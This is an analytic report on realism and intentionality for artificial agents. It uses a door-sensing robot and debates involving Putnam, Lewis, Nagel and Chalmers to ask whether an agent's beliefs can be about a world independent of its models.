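# Objective realism for artificial agents: whether an agent's beliefs can be about a world that exists independently of its models

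## The two claims, and the difference between a modelled and an embedded agent

In philosophy, realism about something is the view that it exists, and is the way it is, regardless of what anyone thinks about it. Most people are realists about some things but not others. A mathematician, for example, may believe that numbers exist and are discovered, but not believe the same about beauty. This report is about realism concerning the physical world, and the beliefs it considers are those of artificial agents, such as a robot navigating a building or a program that books flights.

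Realism about an artificial agent's beliefs consists of two claims. The *independence claim* is that there is a world whose state does not depend on what any agent believes or models. The *aboutness claim* is that the agent's beliefs are about that world, so that the world can make them true or false.

Pohlmann (2024), in *Analytic Nondualism*, uses "objective realism" for the view that takes an objective world as given and tries to derive subjective experience from it. Pohlmann argues against the view, which is described as three beliefs: an objective world exists outside any mind, there is one way that world is, and it fully determines what everyone experiences. The third is a thesis about consciousness, and a robot could be right or wrong about a door whether or not that thesis is true. The first is more relevant, because Pohlmann also defines the objective world as whatever our perceptions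 are perceptions of. The first belief therefore combines two claims, that an objective world exists and that our perceptions are of it, although one can be true without the other.

### Why the claims are separate

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism* entry allows that a table's being square depends on us in one sense, because people design and build tables. Realists accept this kind of dependence but reject any further dependence on beliefs, language or concepts. A door likewise depends on the carpenter who made it, and someone who believes it is shut may push it open, but nobody can open it just by believing it is open.

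The independence claim allows minds to be part of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) gives the example of conscious events. If such events exist, our descendants would be mistaken to dismiss them as illusions, even if they all agreed. A number in a robot's memory is likewise part of the world, and what it is doesn't depend on what the robot or its maker takes it to be.

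The independence claim, as worded above, is also weak because it leaves open what the independent world contains. It is close to what Devitt (2009), in *Hilary and Me*, calls "Fig-Leaf Realism", a commitment merely to there being something independent of us. Devitt thinks a realism worth fighting for should include stones, trees, cats and atoms. Anyone who wants to call a robot right about a door needs a stronger version of the claim, in which the independent world includes doors. Even the weak version has opponents. *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) sets out a dispute between a realist and an idealist. The idealist holds that an observer is a pattern that no world contains, and that shared physical worlds merely emerge.

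Philosophers usually call aboutness intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry defines it as the power of minds and mental states to be about, represent or stand for things and states of affairs. In the entry's example, Ava believes that the French politician Lionel Jospin is a Socialist. Her belief is a state inside her, yet it seems essential to the belief that it is about Jospin, whom she may never have seen. It is hard to explain how a state of one thing can essentially involve another thing far away, and harder still because the other thing need not exist. People can admire Sherlock Holmes, for example, although nobody can kiss him.

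Aboutness is also different from accuracy. If Ava believes the door is open when it is shut, her belief is false but still about the door. This is called *misrepresentation*, and it is possible only for a state that is about something.

Suppose a robot's door sensor has come loose and produces random readings. The door is still open or shut, but no state of the robot is about it. If every agent were cut off from everything in this way, the world would exist without any belief being about it. That would be strange but not contradictory. Devitt argues more generally that realism about the world entails no theory of truth or meaning. His target is an old argument that if an independent reality exists, our thoughts must picture it, and since they cannot, it does not exist. Devitt rejects the first premise, since a failure to represent something would be a fact about us and would not show that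 the thing does not exist.

The aboutness claim, however, cannot be true unless the independence claim is, since beliefs cannot be about an independent world if there isn't one. A looser version, which did not require the world to be independent, could be true even if the independence claim were false. Devitt holds that the correspondence theory of truth, on which a thought is true because of how it relates to reality, is compatible with any view of what reality is like, and an idealist could accept it about a world made of ideas.

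Some philosophers do not separate the two claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Michael Dummett's view that realism is a thesis about truth, namely that every meaningful, non-vague statement is true or false, even if nobody could ever find out which. The same entry calls the puzzle of how beliefs are linked to mind-independent states of affairs the Representation Problem, and describes anti-realists who think it insoluble and conclude that realism is false. That conclusion follows only with the premise Devitt denies. But the anti-realists are right that the independence claim alone does not guarantee that an agent can think about the world.

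### A robot, a door and a counter

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the vocabulary that most formal work shares. An agent and its *environment* interact in steps. At each step the environment is in a *hidden state*, which the agent cannot see directly. The agent receives an *observation*, which is a noisy and incomplete function of the hidden state, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state that depends on the old state, the action and chance. The agent's *world model* describes which states produce which observations and what actions do. The agent's belief is a probability distribution over the hidden states, which assigns each possible state a *degree of belief* between 0 and 1. The world model can be wrong. In Levine's example, a pizza drone's map labels a highway as the delivery address, so the drone sets the pizza down in traffic.

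A very simple agent of this kind is a robot that must judge whether a door is open. Robotics courses use this example, for instance in the University of Chicago's *Class Meeting 03*. In the version used here, the door does not move, the sensor is right 80% of the time whether the door is open or shut, and the robot starts with a 50% degree of belief that the door is open. The sensor's errors are independent, so one mistake does not make the next more likely.

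If the first reading is "open", there are two cases to consider. The chance that the door is open and the sensor reads "open" is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The chance that the door is shut and the sensor reads "open" is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Using Bayes's rule, the robot divides the first chance by the sum of the two, which gives a probability of 0.4 / 0.5, or 80%, that the door is open.

The calculation is simpler in odds. The robot starts at even odds, 1 to 1. An "open" reading is four times as likely from an open door as from a shut one (0.8 against 0.2), so it multiplies the odds that the door is open by 4, and a "closed" reading divides them by 4. After any series of readings, the odds are 4 to the power *n*, where *n* is the number of "open" readings minus the number of "closed" ones. The robot therefore needs to store only *n*. Five "open" readings and three "closed" ones, for example, give the same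 odds as two "open" readings.

| *n* | Odds that the door is open | Degree of belief |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 94.1% (16/17) |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |

In the Chicago exercise, the robot can also push the door. That course uses a slightly different sensor, and one "open" reading raises the robot's belief that the door is open from 50% to 75%. A push opens a shut door four times in five, so pushing should raise the belief to 95% before the robot takes another reading. The belief rises after the push because the door has probably moved. This is the harmless kind of dependence, in which an agent affects the world by acting on it.

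An engineer who designs the door robot will draw a diagram. It has a box for the door, which can be in two states, an arrow from the door to the sensor reading, and an arrow from the reading to the counter, which is labelled "belief that the door is open". No arrow runs from the counter back to the door, so in the diagram the door's state does not depend on the belief. This is the independence claim. The label specifies what the counter is about, which is the aboutness claim. The engineer built both claims into the diagram rather than discovering them.

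The diagram shows both the door and the robot's belief, so the engineer can easily see when the belief is wrong. If the door is shut, there is a 4% chance that the first two readings both come out "open", and then the robot is 94.1% confident of something false. The door in the diagram has only two states and the robot considers both, so the truth is sure to be among its hypotheses. Theorists call this assumption *realizability*, and it can fail for a real door, which might be ajar.

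### Who gets to use the diagram

The robot in the drawing is a *modelled agent*, an agent as represented in someone else's formal description. The description also specifies the *true environment*, the process that produces the agent's observations according to that description. The robot in the corridor is an *embedded agent*, a physical part of the world it has beliefs about. Both can be the same robot. The difference is whether someone else has already specified what its environment contains, such as the door.

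The robot in the corridor cannot compare its counter's value, *n*, directly with the door. It can take another reading or switch on a second sensor, but both only give it more readings.

For practical purposes, the engineer is better off, because an engineer can walk down the corridor and look. But looking takes light, eyes and a brain, which amount to another sensor and another internal state that is supposed to be about the door. The box marked "door" is part of the engineer's own model of the building. A colleague could try to explain what makes that model about a real door by drawing a bigger diagram with the engineer inside it, but the same question would then arise about the colleague's model.

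It is reasonable to be impatient with this. Devitt's realist takes common sense and science more or less at face value, so there are doors, the robot and the engineer are both in a building with one, and nobody has to stand outside the world to say so. This has some force as a defence of the independence claim, but it gives much less support to the claim about aboutness. Devitt remarks that Hilary Putnam's puzzle about reference can be put in a way that takes the independent world for granted. A representation has one causal relation to some things in that world and a different causal relation to others, and the puzzle is which relation settles what it refers to. For example, the door helped to cause the counter's value, but so did the light on the sensor and the voltage in the cable, and an observer with another rule for reading the value could treat it as a belief about something else.

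Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the two situations with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that takes in button presses and outputs pixels. He can hold in his mind every game he might be playing, and he is uncertain only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

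Emmy is inside the world she is trying to affect, and her choice of action is itself a fact about that world. She is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. Because she is smaller than her surroundings, she cannot store an accurate and detailed model of them.

Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic". Their formal example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI assigns a probability to every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so it is a different kind of thing from the computable environments it considers.

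For Alexei both claims are cheap. The game is on one side of the screen and his beliefs are on the other, and anyone watching can compare them. Emmy's case is harder on each count. Her beliefs are among the facts of the world, so the independence claim cannot mean that the world is what remains once the beliefs are taken away. And Demski and Garrabrant point out that the true universe is not in her hypothesis space. Ordinary Bayesian learning starts with a stock of possible worlds and rules out the ones that conflict with the evidence, but every world in Emmy's stock is false in some detail. If her best hypothesis is about her world all the same, its being an exact description cannot be the reason. (Self-reference adds further trouble, since a full model of Emmy's world would have to include the model.)

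Later formal work partly keeps this contrast. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes a decoupled agent, which updates its beliefs only on what it perceives, from an embedded one, which also treats its own actions as evidence about which universe it inhabits. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) separate models of the environment, models of the agent, and models of the two together. They insist that one must ask what an AI system's learned state is a state of before asking whether it is a belief.

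One of their examples, a two-valued hidden state with noisy readings, is close to the door robot. While the hidden state stays fixed, the readings can lead to infinitely many different degrees of belief. The same is true of the counter, since every value of *n* is a different degree of belief, and no physical memory has room for them all. A robot that keeps *n* in a single byte runs out of new values at around 127. By then its confidence is so close to certainty that the limit makes no practical difference, but strictly speaking the physical robot differs from the one in the diagram.

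### What sort of evidence could bear on each claim

- Philosophical argument bears on both claims, and it is the only kind of evidence that can address the independence claim directly.
- Theorems about agents usually start from a true environment that the mathematician has specified, so they assume independence. They can show what an agent's states or behaviour must be like if it is to do well in that environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025), for example, proves that goal-directed agents must acquire a world model to reach a certain flexibility of behaviour. That helps the aboutness claim, though Levine cautions about a related theorem that it leaves open how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally.
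- In a simulation the programmer writes the world, and independence is again a premise. A simulation can still show whether an agent with too little memory, or with the wrong hypotheses, ends up tracking that world.
- Experiments on trained networks look for internal states that match some feature of the world the experimenters already know about. They bear on aboutness only.
- The observed conduct of AI agents includes cases where an agent took real surroundings for a simulation. These are candidates for misrepresentation outside the laboratory, and they count as errors only if there was a fact about where the agent was.
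- Agreement between agents is the nearest thing to empirical support for independence. Levine describes work by Wentworth and Lorell on when the internal variables of two models that predict equally well must translate into one another. If separately built agents arrive at the same concepts, a common world would explain it. So might common training data.

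## Arguments over whether there is a world independent of every model

The simplest argument for the independence claim, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, makes in *The Useful Idea of Truth*, is that predictions sometimes fail. Someone who firmly believes they can fly may step off a cliff expecting to be safe, but they will still fall. Beliefs determine what a person predicts. Because results sometimes differ from predictions, Yudkowsky uses a separate word, "reality", for whatever determines the results.

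His other example is an AI that stores a 98% probability that it is a cloudless day, and expects its camera to detect blue through the window 99.9% of the time on such a day. Then somebody ships the computer to another continent, and the camera detects the purple-black of night. The AI works out that its memory held "day" when it was night, and stores a new belief. It also knows that writing "day" back into its memory would not turn the sky blue.

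The door robot can get into the same position. Suppose the door is shut, but a run of misleading readings has brought the counter to 3, so the robot is 98.5% confident that the door is open. It should then expect about 79% of its further readings to be "open". Only 20% will be, whatever the counter's value, and the counter will return to zero after five more readings on average.

Surprise alone doesn't show that its cause lies outside the agent. A loose sensor producing random readings would surprise the robot too, and dreamers are surprised by things their own brains produce. A surprise might even have no cause. Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, describes a "Chaos Hypothesis" on which a person's experiences are random and uncaused, and look orderly only by a huge coincidence. He thinks this is extraordinarily unlikely, but he can't rule it out.

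The AI's success after the surprise is better evidence than the surprise itself. Once the AI has changed its belief to "night", it correctly predicts when the sky will get light. If its camera readings were random, changing the belief would not help it predict the next one. The argument is therefore an inference to the best explanation, since an independent world would explain both why predictions fail and why some corrections work. Anyone who thinks these facts need no explanation can resist the argument.

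### Whether "the territory" is one more model

Yudkowsky's readers often call beliefs the map and the world the territory. Instrumentalists, who regard theories as tools for predicting observations, can accept everything in the cliff example and still reply that the territory is part of the map. On their view, "there is an external source of my observations" is a model, and often a useful one. They argue that the only evidence anyone has is that people can sometimes predict later observations from earlier ones. People posited an external world to explain that success, and realists then treated it as beyond question.

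Instrumentalism is more sensible than it may sound. Physicists use quantum mechanics and general relativity where each works, although nobody has reconciled the two. Instrumentalism also doesn't lead to solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists, because solipsism makes no useful predictions and an instrumentalist therefore has no reason to adopt it.

An instrumentalist can also describe the AI's surprise without mentioning a world outside its models. One model gave "blue" a high probability, the camera detected black, and another model now predicts better. An engineer could program the whole revision from that description, but it doesn't explain why the camera detected black.

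The instrumentalist might say that the daytime model was used outside its domain of validity, the range of cases in which it works. But the model did not determine that range, or it would have predicted its own failure. No better model determined it either, since the sky would have been black even if nobody had ever thought of night. Something other than the models determines where each of them works, and that is what Yudkowsky means by reality. The instrumentalist might instead say that the sky was black because it was night, but this explains the black sky only if it really was night, not if "it was night" is just a device for predicting black skies.

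The instrumentalist can avoid assuming an independent world by treating the patterns in observations as a brute fact. This is consistent, but it leaves the success of prediction unexplained. A commenter on *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that refusing to explain prediction can't count as the simpler explanation of it. The instrumentalist can answer that "something fixes the results" is hardly an explanation either, because it predicts nothing in particular. The predictions come from astronomy, which both sides use. This is a fair objection to the bare claim that something exists independently of every model, which Devitt also thought too weak to be worth defending. It has less force against a realism that says planets and doors exist independently too.

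Yudkowsky describes a case in which realism and instrumentalism seem to recommend different actions. A photon sent into the void between galaxies will eventually be so far away that the expansion of the universe prevents it from ever returning. No observation could then show whether it still exists. Yudkowsky thinks that it plainly does, and that such questions can matter, for example in deciding whether to send a colony ship equally far. An instrumentalist can keep the model in which the ship survives, since it is the simplest one that fits what people have seen. But someone who sends the ship for the colonists' sake is using the model for more than predicting what they themselves will observe, and it is hard to see how such a person differs from a realist.

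Pragmatists connect truth with usefulness more broadly. One commenter on the LessWrong essay defines truth as what it is useful to believe. Useful beliefs are usually those that predict experience, but the commenter allows that they may also include unfalsifiable beliefs that help people coordinate, as in religion. Another commenter recommends using correspondence, prediction and coherence together, and dropping any that does too badly by the standards of the others.

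A realist in the same discussion objects that a stopped clock gives the right time to anyone who happens to look at the right moment. The pragmatist can reply that trusting stopped clocks is a bad policy. A harder case for the pragmatist is a robot that suffers serious damage whenever it drives into a shut door. The robot may do best if it leans towards believing that doors are shut, and its belief that an open door is shut would then be true under the simple definition of truth. To avoid this, a pragmatist has to count only usefulness for prediction, which is close to instrumentalism.

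Pragmatism is a thesis about truth, however, and a pragmatist can accept that a world exists independently of every model. People can be wrong about which beliefs will be useful, so their beliefs don't determine what is useful.

### The Game of Life dispute

The author of the LessWrong essay, whom commenters call Gordon, is closer to the instrumentalists. If a belief is true when it matches the territory, Gordon argues, then people must assume a territory before they have any way of telling what is true. They can do without the assumption by calling beliefs true to the extent that they predict experience. Experience is the right starting point because even the suspicion that one is mad or dreaming comes from experience. An external world may still come in later, as a conclusion from the evidence. (Müller's mathematical derivation of an external world from assumptions about observers is a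 more radical relative of this idea.)

Gordon worries mainly that people who take an external world for granted soon also assume a "view from nowhere", a description of the world from no observer's position. A commenter replied with an example from the Game of Life, a mathematical toy invented by John Conway in which each cell of a grid is either on or off. At every step, a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its present state and the number of its eight neighbours that are on.

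People have built working computers out of such cells, so a large enough grid could contain observers, or at least things that behave like them. If the grid is N cells wide and N cells high, a list of N² ones and zeros describes it completely at each step. The commenter called this list a view from nowhere. Gordon answered that the example works only because we are outside the grid. An observer inside could never write the list, Gordon argued, and we are in the same position in our own world.

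The commenter then imagined two inhabitants of the grid. One says that a complete list exists and is 99.99% confident that its entries obey certain rules. The other says that anyone who can't recite every entry is talking nonsense. Gordon wouldn't defend the second inhabitant in quite those terms, but replied that the first has only inferred the list from inside the grid and should be wary of building on it. When pressed, Gordon conceded that the first inhabitant is right, but only by coincidence. The commenter objected that an inhabitant whose hypothesis keeps making successful predictions has a good reason to believe it. Gordon accepted that such predictions could raise credence in the hypothesis towards certainty, and objected only to assuming it from the start.

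By the end, the two disagreed mainly about whether an external world should be a premise or a conclusion. The argument lasted so long because they confused questions that have different answers.

One question is whether a complete description of the world exists. The Game of Life has one, which shows that the idea makes sense. But the commenter stipulated the grid, just as the engineer in the previous section drew the door, so the example can't show that our own universe has such a description. The independence claim doesn't require a complete description. It requires only that the cells be on or off whatever anyone thinks or, as another participant put it, that the bits can exist without any view of them.

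The two sides do agree that an inhabitant can't hold the complete description in its memory unless the grid is very repetitive, because the inhabitant, like Emmy, is smaller than the world around it.

The remaining question is whether truth requires a complete description of the world. Gordon thinks a correspondence theory requires at least the possibility of a view from nowhere, since otherwise there is nothing to check beliefs against. But an inhabitant's belief that one particular cell is on is true if that cell is on, whatever the states of the other cells. A commenter sympathetic to realism also admits that nobody can check correspondence directly, and that people check predictions instead. This makes it harder to know which beliefs are true, but whether a belief is true still doesn't depend on anyone knowing it.

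### Nagel's view from nowhere

The phrase comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, whose book *The View from Nowhere* is about our ability to consider the world from "nowhere in particular". His earlier lecture *The Limits of Objectivity* (Nagel, 1979) describes objectivity as a method. To understand something more objectively, we step back from our present view of it and form a new conception that includes the old view as part of the world. We then treat the old view as an appearance, which the new conception may confirm or correct.

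Physics developed this way, according to Nagel. People first noticed that objects cause perceptions by acting on the body. They then realized that the properties that cause perceptions also affect other objects and can exist when nobody perceives them, so these properties need not resemble how they look or feel. Finally, people tried to describe those properties without relying on human senses. The result is a "centerless" picture of the world that creatures with quite different senses could share.

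Yudkowsky's AI takes the first of these steps when it treats "my memory held 'day'" and "it was night" as two facts about one world. The door robot can't take this step because it stores only *n* and cannot represent the counter as another thing in the building.

Nagel is a firm realist. Sedivy (2019), summarizing his work for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the core of his realism as the idea that we are contained in a world that transcends our minds. But he denies that the objective picture of that world could ever be complete. However much we learn about a cockroach's sense of taste, he says, we won't know exactly how scrambled eggs taste to it. The taste is still real, so "reality is not just objective reality". More memory or greater intelligence would not remove this limit.

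If Nagel is right, the independence claim would still be true even if Gordon is correct that no complete view from nowhere exists. Nagel says he has not given up the idea of how the world really is, only the idea that objective understanding could capture all of it. The philosopher Bernard Williams found Nagel's slogan unclear. In *A Passion for the Beyond*, in the London Review of Books, Williams points out that Nagel treats objectivity as a style of understanding, not a way that some things exist. In those terms, Nagel's point is that some facts cannot be grasped through one style of understanding, which does not threaten realism.

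Nagel's argument is less persuasive to someone who already doubts that the world exists independently of every model. He argues that stepping back from appearances is reasonable only if we and our appearances are parts of a larger reality. An instrumentalist will say that stepping back is reasonable because it has worked.

### Simulated worlds

Chalmers argues that if someone has spent their whole life connected to a computer simulation, most of their beliefs about their surroundings are true. On the usual view, nearly all of these beliefs are false, because the tables and chairs the person seems to see don't exist.

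He compares the person's situation with a set of claims about the world: that computation underlies physics, that beings outside space and time created the physical world, and that minds are outside it but interact with it. People could accept any of these and still believe in tables. If electrons turned out to consist of bits, there would still be electrons, just as there are still molecules although they consist of atoms. Many people already believe in a creator, and Descartes believed in non-physical minds. People could also accept all the claims at once and still believe in tables. With the added detail that the creators designed the computation as a simulation, the combined claims describe exactly the situation of the person in the simulation. That person's world therefore contains tables, though the person doesn't know what they ultimately consist of.

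One objection is that a simulation of a table is not a table. Chalmers replies that any computation detailed enough to simulate all of physics could also underlie a real physical world, and that how or why someone built the computer doesn't matter. But he requires the computation to cause the person's experiences in the right way.

In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, Chalmers traces this to the view that physical theories describe only structure, so that a photon is whatever plays the photon's role. Terry Horgan objects that we are directly acquainted with spatial properties, and that a simulated person is wrong to attribute those properties to anything around them. Chalmers grants that our naive picture of space would be false in a simulation. He replies that relativity has already shown that picture to be false, yet it is still true that the basketball player Michael Jordan is over six feet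 tall.

This disagreement is mostly about the aboutness claim. Both philosophers can accept that a computer is running and that the person's beliefs do not control it. They disagree about whether "there is a table here" is true of what the computer is doing. Putnam had earlier suggested an answer similar to Chalmers's, but Chalmers does not base his on a theory of reference.

Engineers often train robots in simulation, and for such robots the independence claim is the easier of the two. Suppose the door robot is trained in a simulated corridor, where the door is a single number in the computer's memory, 1 for open and 0 for shut. That number depends on the computer, the power supply and the programmer, much as a real door depends on a carpenter. It does not depend on the robot's counter, and the robot can be wrong about it. A world can therefore be independent of an agent even if it is not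 fundamental, meaning that something else underlies it. It can also be very crude. Chalmers considers a simulation that contains tables but no atoms, and concludes that its inhabitants would be right to believe in tables and wrong to believe in atoms.

Simulations can also be small. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, discusses Eric Schwitzgebel's example of a simulation that contains only one city. Chalmers doubts that this could work for long. Someone who came home to New York from San Francisco would have detailed memories of the trip, and producing those memories would probably require a detailed simulation of San Francisco. This reply is weaker for a language model in a simulated office. The model learned about San Francisco from text that people wrote, so the office's designers never had to simulate the city. They could simulate just one room, and most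 of what the model expected to find outside would be missing.

The independence claim may fail in a simulation that is made up as it goes along. In one of Chalmers's cases, the creators simulate only the room a person is in and add other places when the person goes there. To avoid discovery, they make each new place fit the person's memories and beliefs, so what is behind the next door depends partly on what the person believes is there. A language model could produce the same dependence by accident if it generates an agent's surroundings from a transcript that includes the agent's stated expectations. The agent's predictions would succeed, but their success would not be evidence of a world that existed before the agent looked.

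## Arguments over what makes a belief about one thing rather than another

The door robot's counter varies with the light on its sensor and the voltage in its cable as well as with the door, so we have to explain what makes it about the door rather than the light or the voltage. If we say the engineer's label makes it about the door, we then have to explain what makes the engineer's own word "door" about doors.

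A natural answer is that words refer to whatever makes what people say with them true. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, gives the example of a detective who says that "Jack the Ripper" did various things. If one person did them all, the name refers to that person, and if nobody fits perfectly, it may refer to whoever comes closest. Lewis thinks many new words get their reference like this. But the detective's description uses older words, which must already refer to something. Hilary Putnam showed that reference would be far too easy if the older words had got theirs in the same way, all at once, from everything people believe.

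### Three sprinters and a shuffle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* illustrates Putnam's permutation argument with three sprinters. A small theory contains three true sentences: Bolt is Jamaican, Powell is Jamaican, and Gatlin is not Jamaican. Maddy, a four-year-old, hears these sentences at the track but mixes up the names. She also thinks "is Jamaican" describes whoever is in the outside or middle lane, where Gatlin and Bolt are lining up.

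| Word | Usual reference | Maddy's reference |
|---|---|---|
| "Bolt" | Bolt | Gatlin |
| "Powell" | Powell | Bolt |
| "Gatlin" | Gatlin | Powell |
| "is Jamaican" | Bolt and Powell | Gatlin and Bolt |

Maddy uses "Bolt" to refer to Gatlin, "Powell" to refer to Bolt, and "Gatlin" to refer to Powell. By "Jamaican" she means being in one of two lanes, which are Gatlin's and Bolt's. As she means them, "Bolt is Jamaican", "Powell is Jamaican" and "Gatlin is not Jamaican" are all true, and "Gatlin is Jamaican" is false, just as in ordinary English. Anyone who checked only which of these sentences she accepts would think she understood them perfectly.

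The trick works for any number of objects. Suppose every object in the world has exactly one replacement, and no two objects share one. Each name now refers to the replacement of its old referent, and each predicate applies to the replacements of the things it used to apply to. A name's new referent then falls under the new predicate exactly when its old referent fell under the old one, so every simple sentence keeps its truth value. So does every sentence that combines simple ones using "not", "and" or "every", because the shuffle doesn't add or remove any objects. Ten objects allow 3,628,800 arrangements, only one of which is the usual one. The replacements can also come from outside the original group. If "Bolt", "Gatlin" and "Powell" refer to the numbers 3, 4 and 5, and "is Jamaican" applies to odd numbers, the three sentences are still true.

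Putnam devised a way to shuffle reference that a change in the world would not expose. In the sprinter example, Maddy would start rejecting sentences that other people accept if the sprinters changed lanes. Putnam avoided this problem with predicates whose reference varies with the circumstances. If a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cats\*" are cherries and "mats\*" are trees. If a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, cats\* are cats and mats\* are mats. In all other cases, cats\* are cherries and mats\* are quarks, so "A cat\* is on a mat\*" is false because no cherry is on a quark. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this sentence has the same truth value as "A cat is on a mat" in every possible world, although cats\* are cherries in the actual one.

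### The ideal theory that cannot be false

Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*, uses the same idea to argue against a view he calls metaphysical realism. A metaphysical realist believes that even a theory that is ideal by human standards might be false. Such a theory is consistent and complete, predicts every observation correctly, and is as simple and elegant as anyone could want.

Suppose the world has infinitely many parts and that the theory entails this. In logic, a model of a theory is a collection of objects, possibly just numbers, with an assignment of the theory's words to them that makes every sentence of the theory true. A consistent theory of this kind has a model of every infinite size, so Putnam picks one with as many objects as the world has parts. He pairs each object with a different part of the world and lets the words refer to the parts instead. Every sentence of the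 theory is then true of the world.

The realist will object that this interpretation gets the meanings of the words wrong. Putnam asks what could make it wrong. It agrees with every observation, because it makes "there is a cow in front of me" true whenever there seems to be a cow there, and it makes the whole theory true. He concludes that nobody can make sense of the idea that an ideal theory is false. According to PhilPapers, he took such radical indeterminacy, in which "cat" might refer to cherries, to be an absurd consequence of metaphysical realism and therefore a reason to reject it.

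The argument needs less logic than this suggests, and Lewis points out that the theory doesn't have to be ideal. If words can refer to anything, almost any consistent theory is true of almost any world with enough things in it, even a theory on which all doors are cheese. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman made much the same point against Bertrand Russell in 1928.

Lewis also notes that Putnam's argument would destroy little of realism. There would still be a world that nobody imagined into existence, with parts and relations between them. The only problem would be that words could refer to those parts in too many ways. In this report's terms, the argument threatens the aboutness claim but not the independence claim.

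### Internal realism

Putnam's solution was to stop looking for a relation between words and the world that holds outside every theory. He kept what he called *internal realism*, an empirical theory about speakers. It says that people build symbolic representations of their surroundings, and that the correspondence between their words and the world helps explain why using language gets them what they want. But this correspondence is part of our theory of speakers, and nothing outside our theories has to fix what the theory's own words refer to. Putnam held, as Michael Dummett did, that to understand a sentence is to know what would verify it, and on this view it is a tautology that "cow" refers to cows.

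An internal realist can allow for ordinary misrepresentation, and so can say that the door robot's counter is about the door and is wrong today. The internal realist denies only that an error could survive ideal inquiry. For example, there could not be a building without doors if the best possible theory implied that it had them.

Putnam had another reason for the view. He considers a world that is just a straight line. It can be described as containing infinitely small points, or as containing only segments, with "point" as shorthand for a set of shrinking segments. Putnam thinks both descriptions are correct, so whether points are objects depends on the description. He argues that so many features of the world would turn out like this that nothing would be left to say about how it is in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sides with a reply by Thomas Barrett and Hans Halvorson,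 who say that these are one theory with different starting vocabulary, so points exist on both descriptions and the dispute is only over which terms to define.

Lewis called internal realism "realism feigned", because its supporters plan to talk exactly as realists do without meaning to describe a world that could turn out otherwise. According to PhilPapers, Putnam himself had abandoned the view by 1990 for what he called natural realism, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the change to doubts about his appeal to verification. But his argument against metaphysical realism doesn't depend on internal realism, so realists still need to answer it.

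### Causes and natural kinds

Many realists reply that "cat" refers to cats because cats, and not cherries, cause people to use the word. Putnam objected that this causal theory is "just more theory". A shuffle can reinterpret "causes" along with all the other words, so every sentence of a causal theory of reference will also be true on the shuffled interpretation, with "causes" standing for some other relation.

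Lewis, following Devitt, replies that Putnam has confused obeying a constraint with describing it. The realist claims that a correct interpretation has to link words with their causes, not just make the sentence "words refer to their causes" true. Maddy could learn to say "the name 'Bolt' refers to the man whose parents called him that", and some shuffle would make her sentence true while linking the name to Gatlin.

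Putnam can ask what the words in this reply refer to, and ask the same about each later reply. Lewis accepts that the realist can never win under these rules. But the realist's account of reference may still be correct, and its words may refer because of the links they describe.

The logician Michael Resnick gave a more technical reason for the distinction. Putnam assumes that an interpretation meets every condition anyone could impose if it makes all of a theory's sentences true. That would follow if the theory could express every such condition. But Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent theory strong enough for elementary arithmetic can't define its own truth, so the theory can't express the condition that all its sentences be true. The 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an apparent consensus that Lewis and Resnick are right, but leaves open whether newer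 defences of Putnam by Barry Taylor and Tim Button succeed.

The door robot makes Lewis's distinction easier to accept. A cable connects its counter to one door, and would even if nobody had a word for cables. The robot has no theory of reference for anyone to reinterpret. A defender of Putnam can still reinterpret the engineer's description of the cable, but the counter would stay connected to the same door.

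Lewis thought causal theories of reference often work but sometimes fail, so he relied mainly on the idea that some things are better suited to be referred to than others. Most classes of things are arbitrary, such as the class containing one sparrow, some coffee and a left shoe, but a few match real similarities in nature. The best candidates are the fundamental properties of physics, such as mass and charge. Cats and puddles rank lower because defining them in terms of physics takes a long chain of definitions, and arbitrary classes need far longer chains. For Lewis, the correct interpretation is the one that best balances making people's beliefs true against giving their words natural referents. An interpretation on which "cat" refers to cherries in some circumstances and to cats in others gives the word a very unnatural referent.

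This reply requires a world that is already divided into kinds, so Lewis defends the aboutness claim by strengthening the independence claim. Putnam called such talk "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". The reply also leaves some indeterminacy, and Lewis admits that rabbits may be only slightly better referents than undetached parts of rabbits.

Naturalness also can't determine which of two things of the same kind a belief is about. If a corridor has two identical doors and the robot's sensor points at the left one, the counter is about the left door, even though both doors are equally natural referents. Lewis could appeal to causation through a description such as "the door that produces these readings", but this robot has no descriptions. For very simple agents, at least, some actual connection to the thing has to determine what the belief is about.

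### What a brain in a vat can think about

Putnam applied the idea that reference depends on causal connections to the old worry that we might be brains in vats. He imagined brains that a computer has stimulated all their lives, so that they seem to see trees and people but have never had any contact with real vats. When one of them thinks "I am a brain in a vat", its word "vat" refers to something in the computer program, if it refers to anything. The brain is not inside that thing, so its thought is false. Putnam inferred that we are not brains in vats.

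The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Putnam's brain-in-a-vat argument shows less than he wanted. Someone could consistently believe that they might have been a brain in a vat and that, if so, they could never have had that thought.

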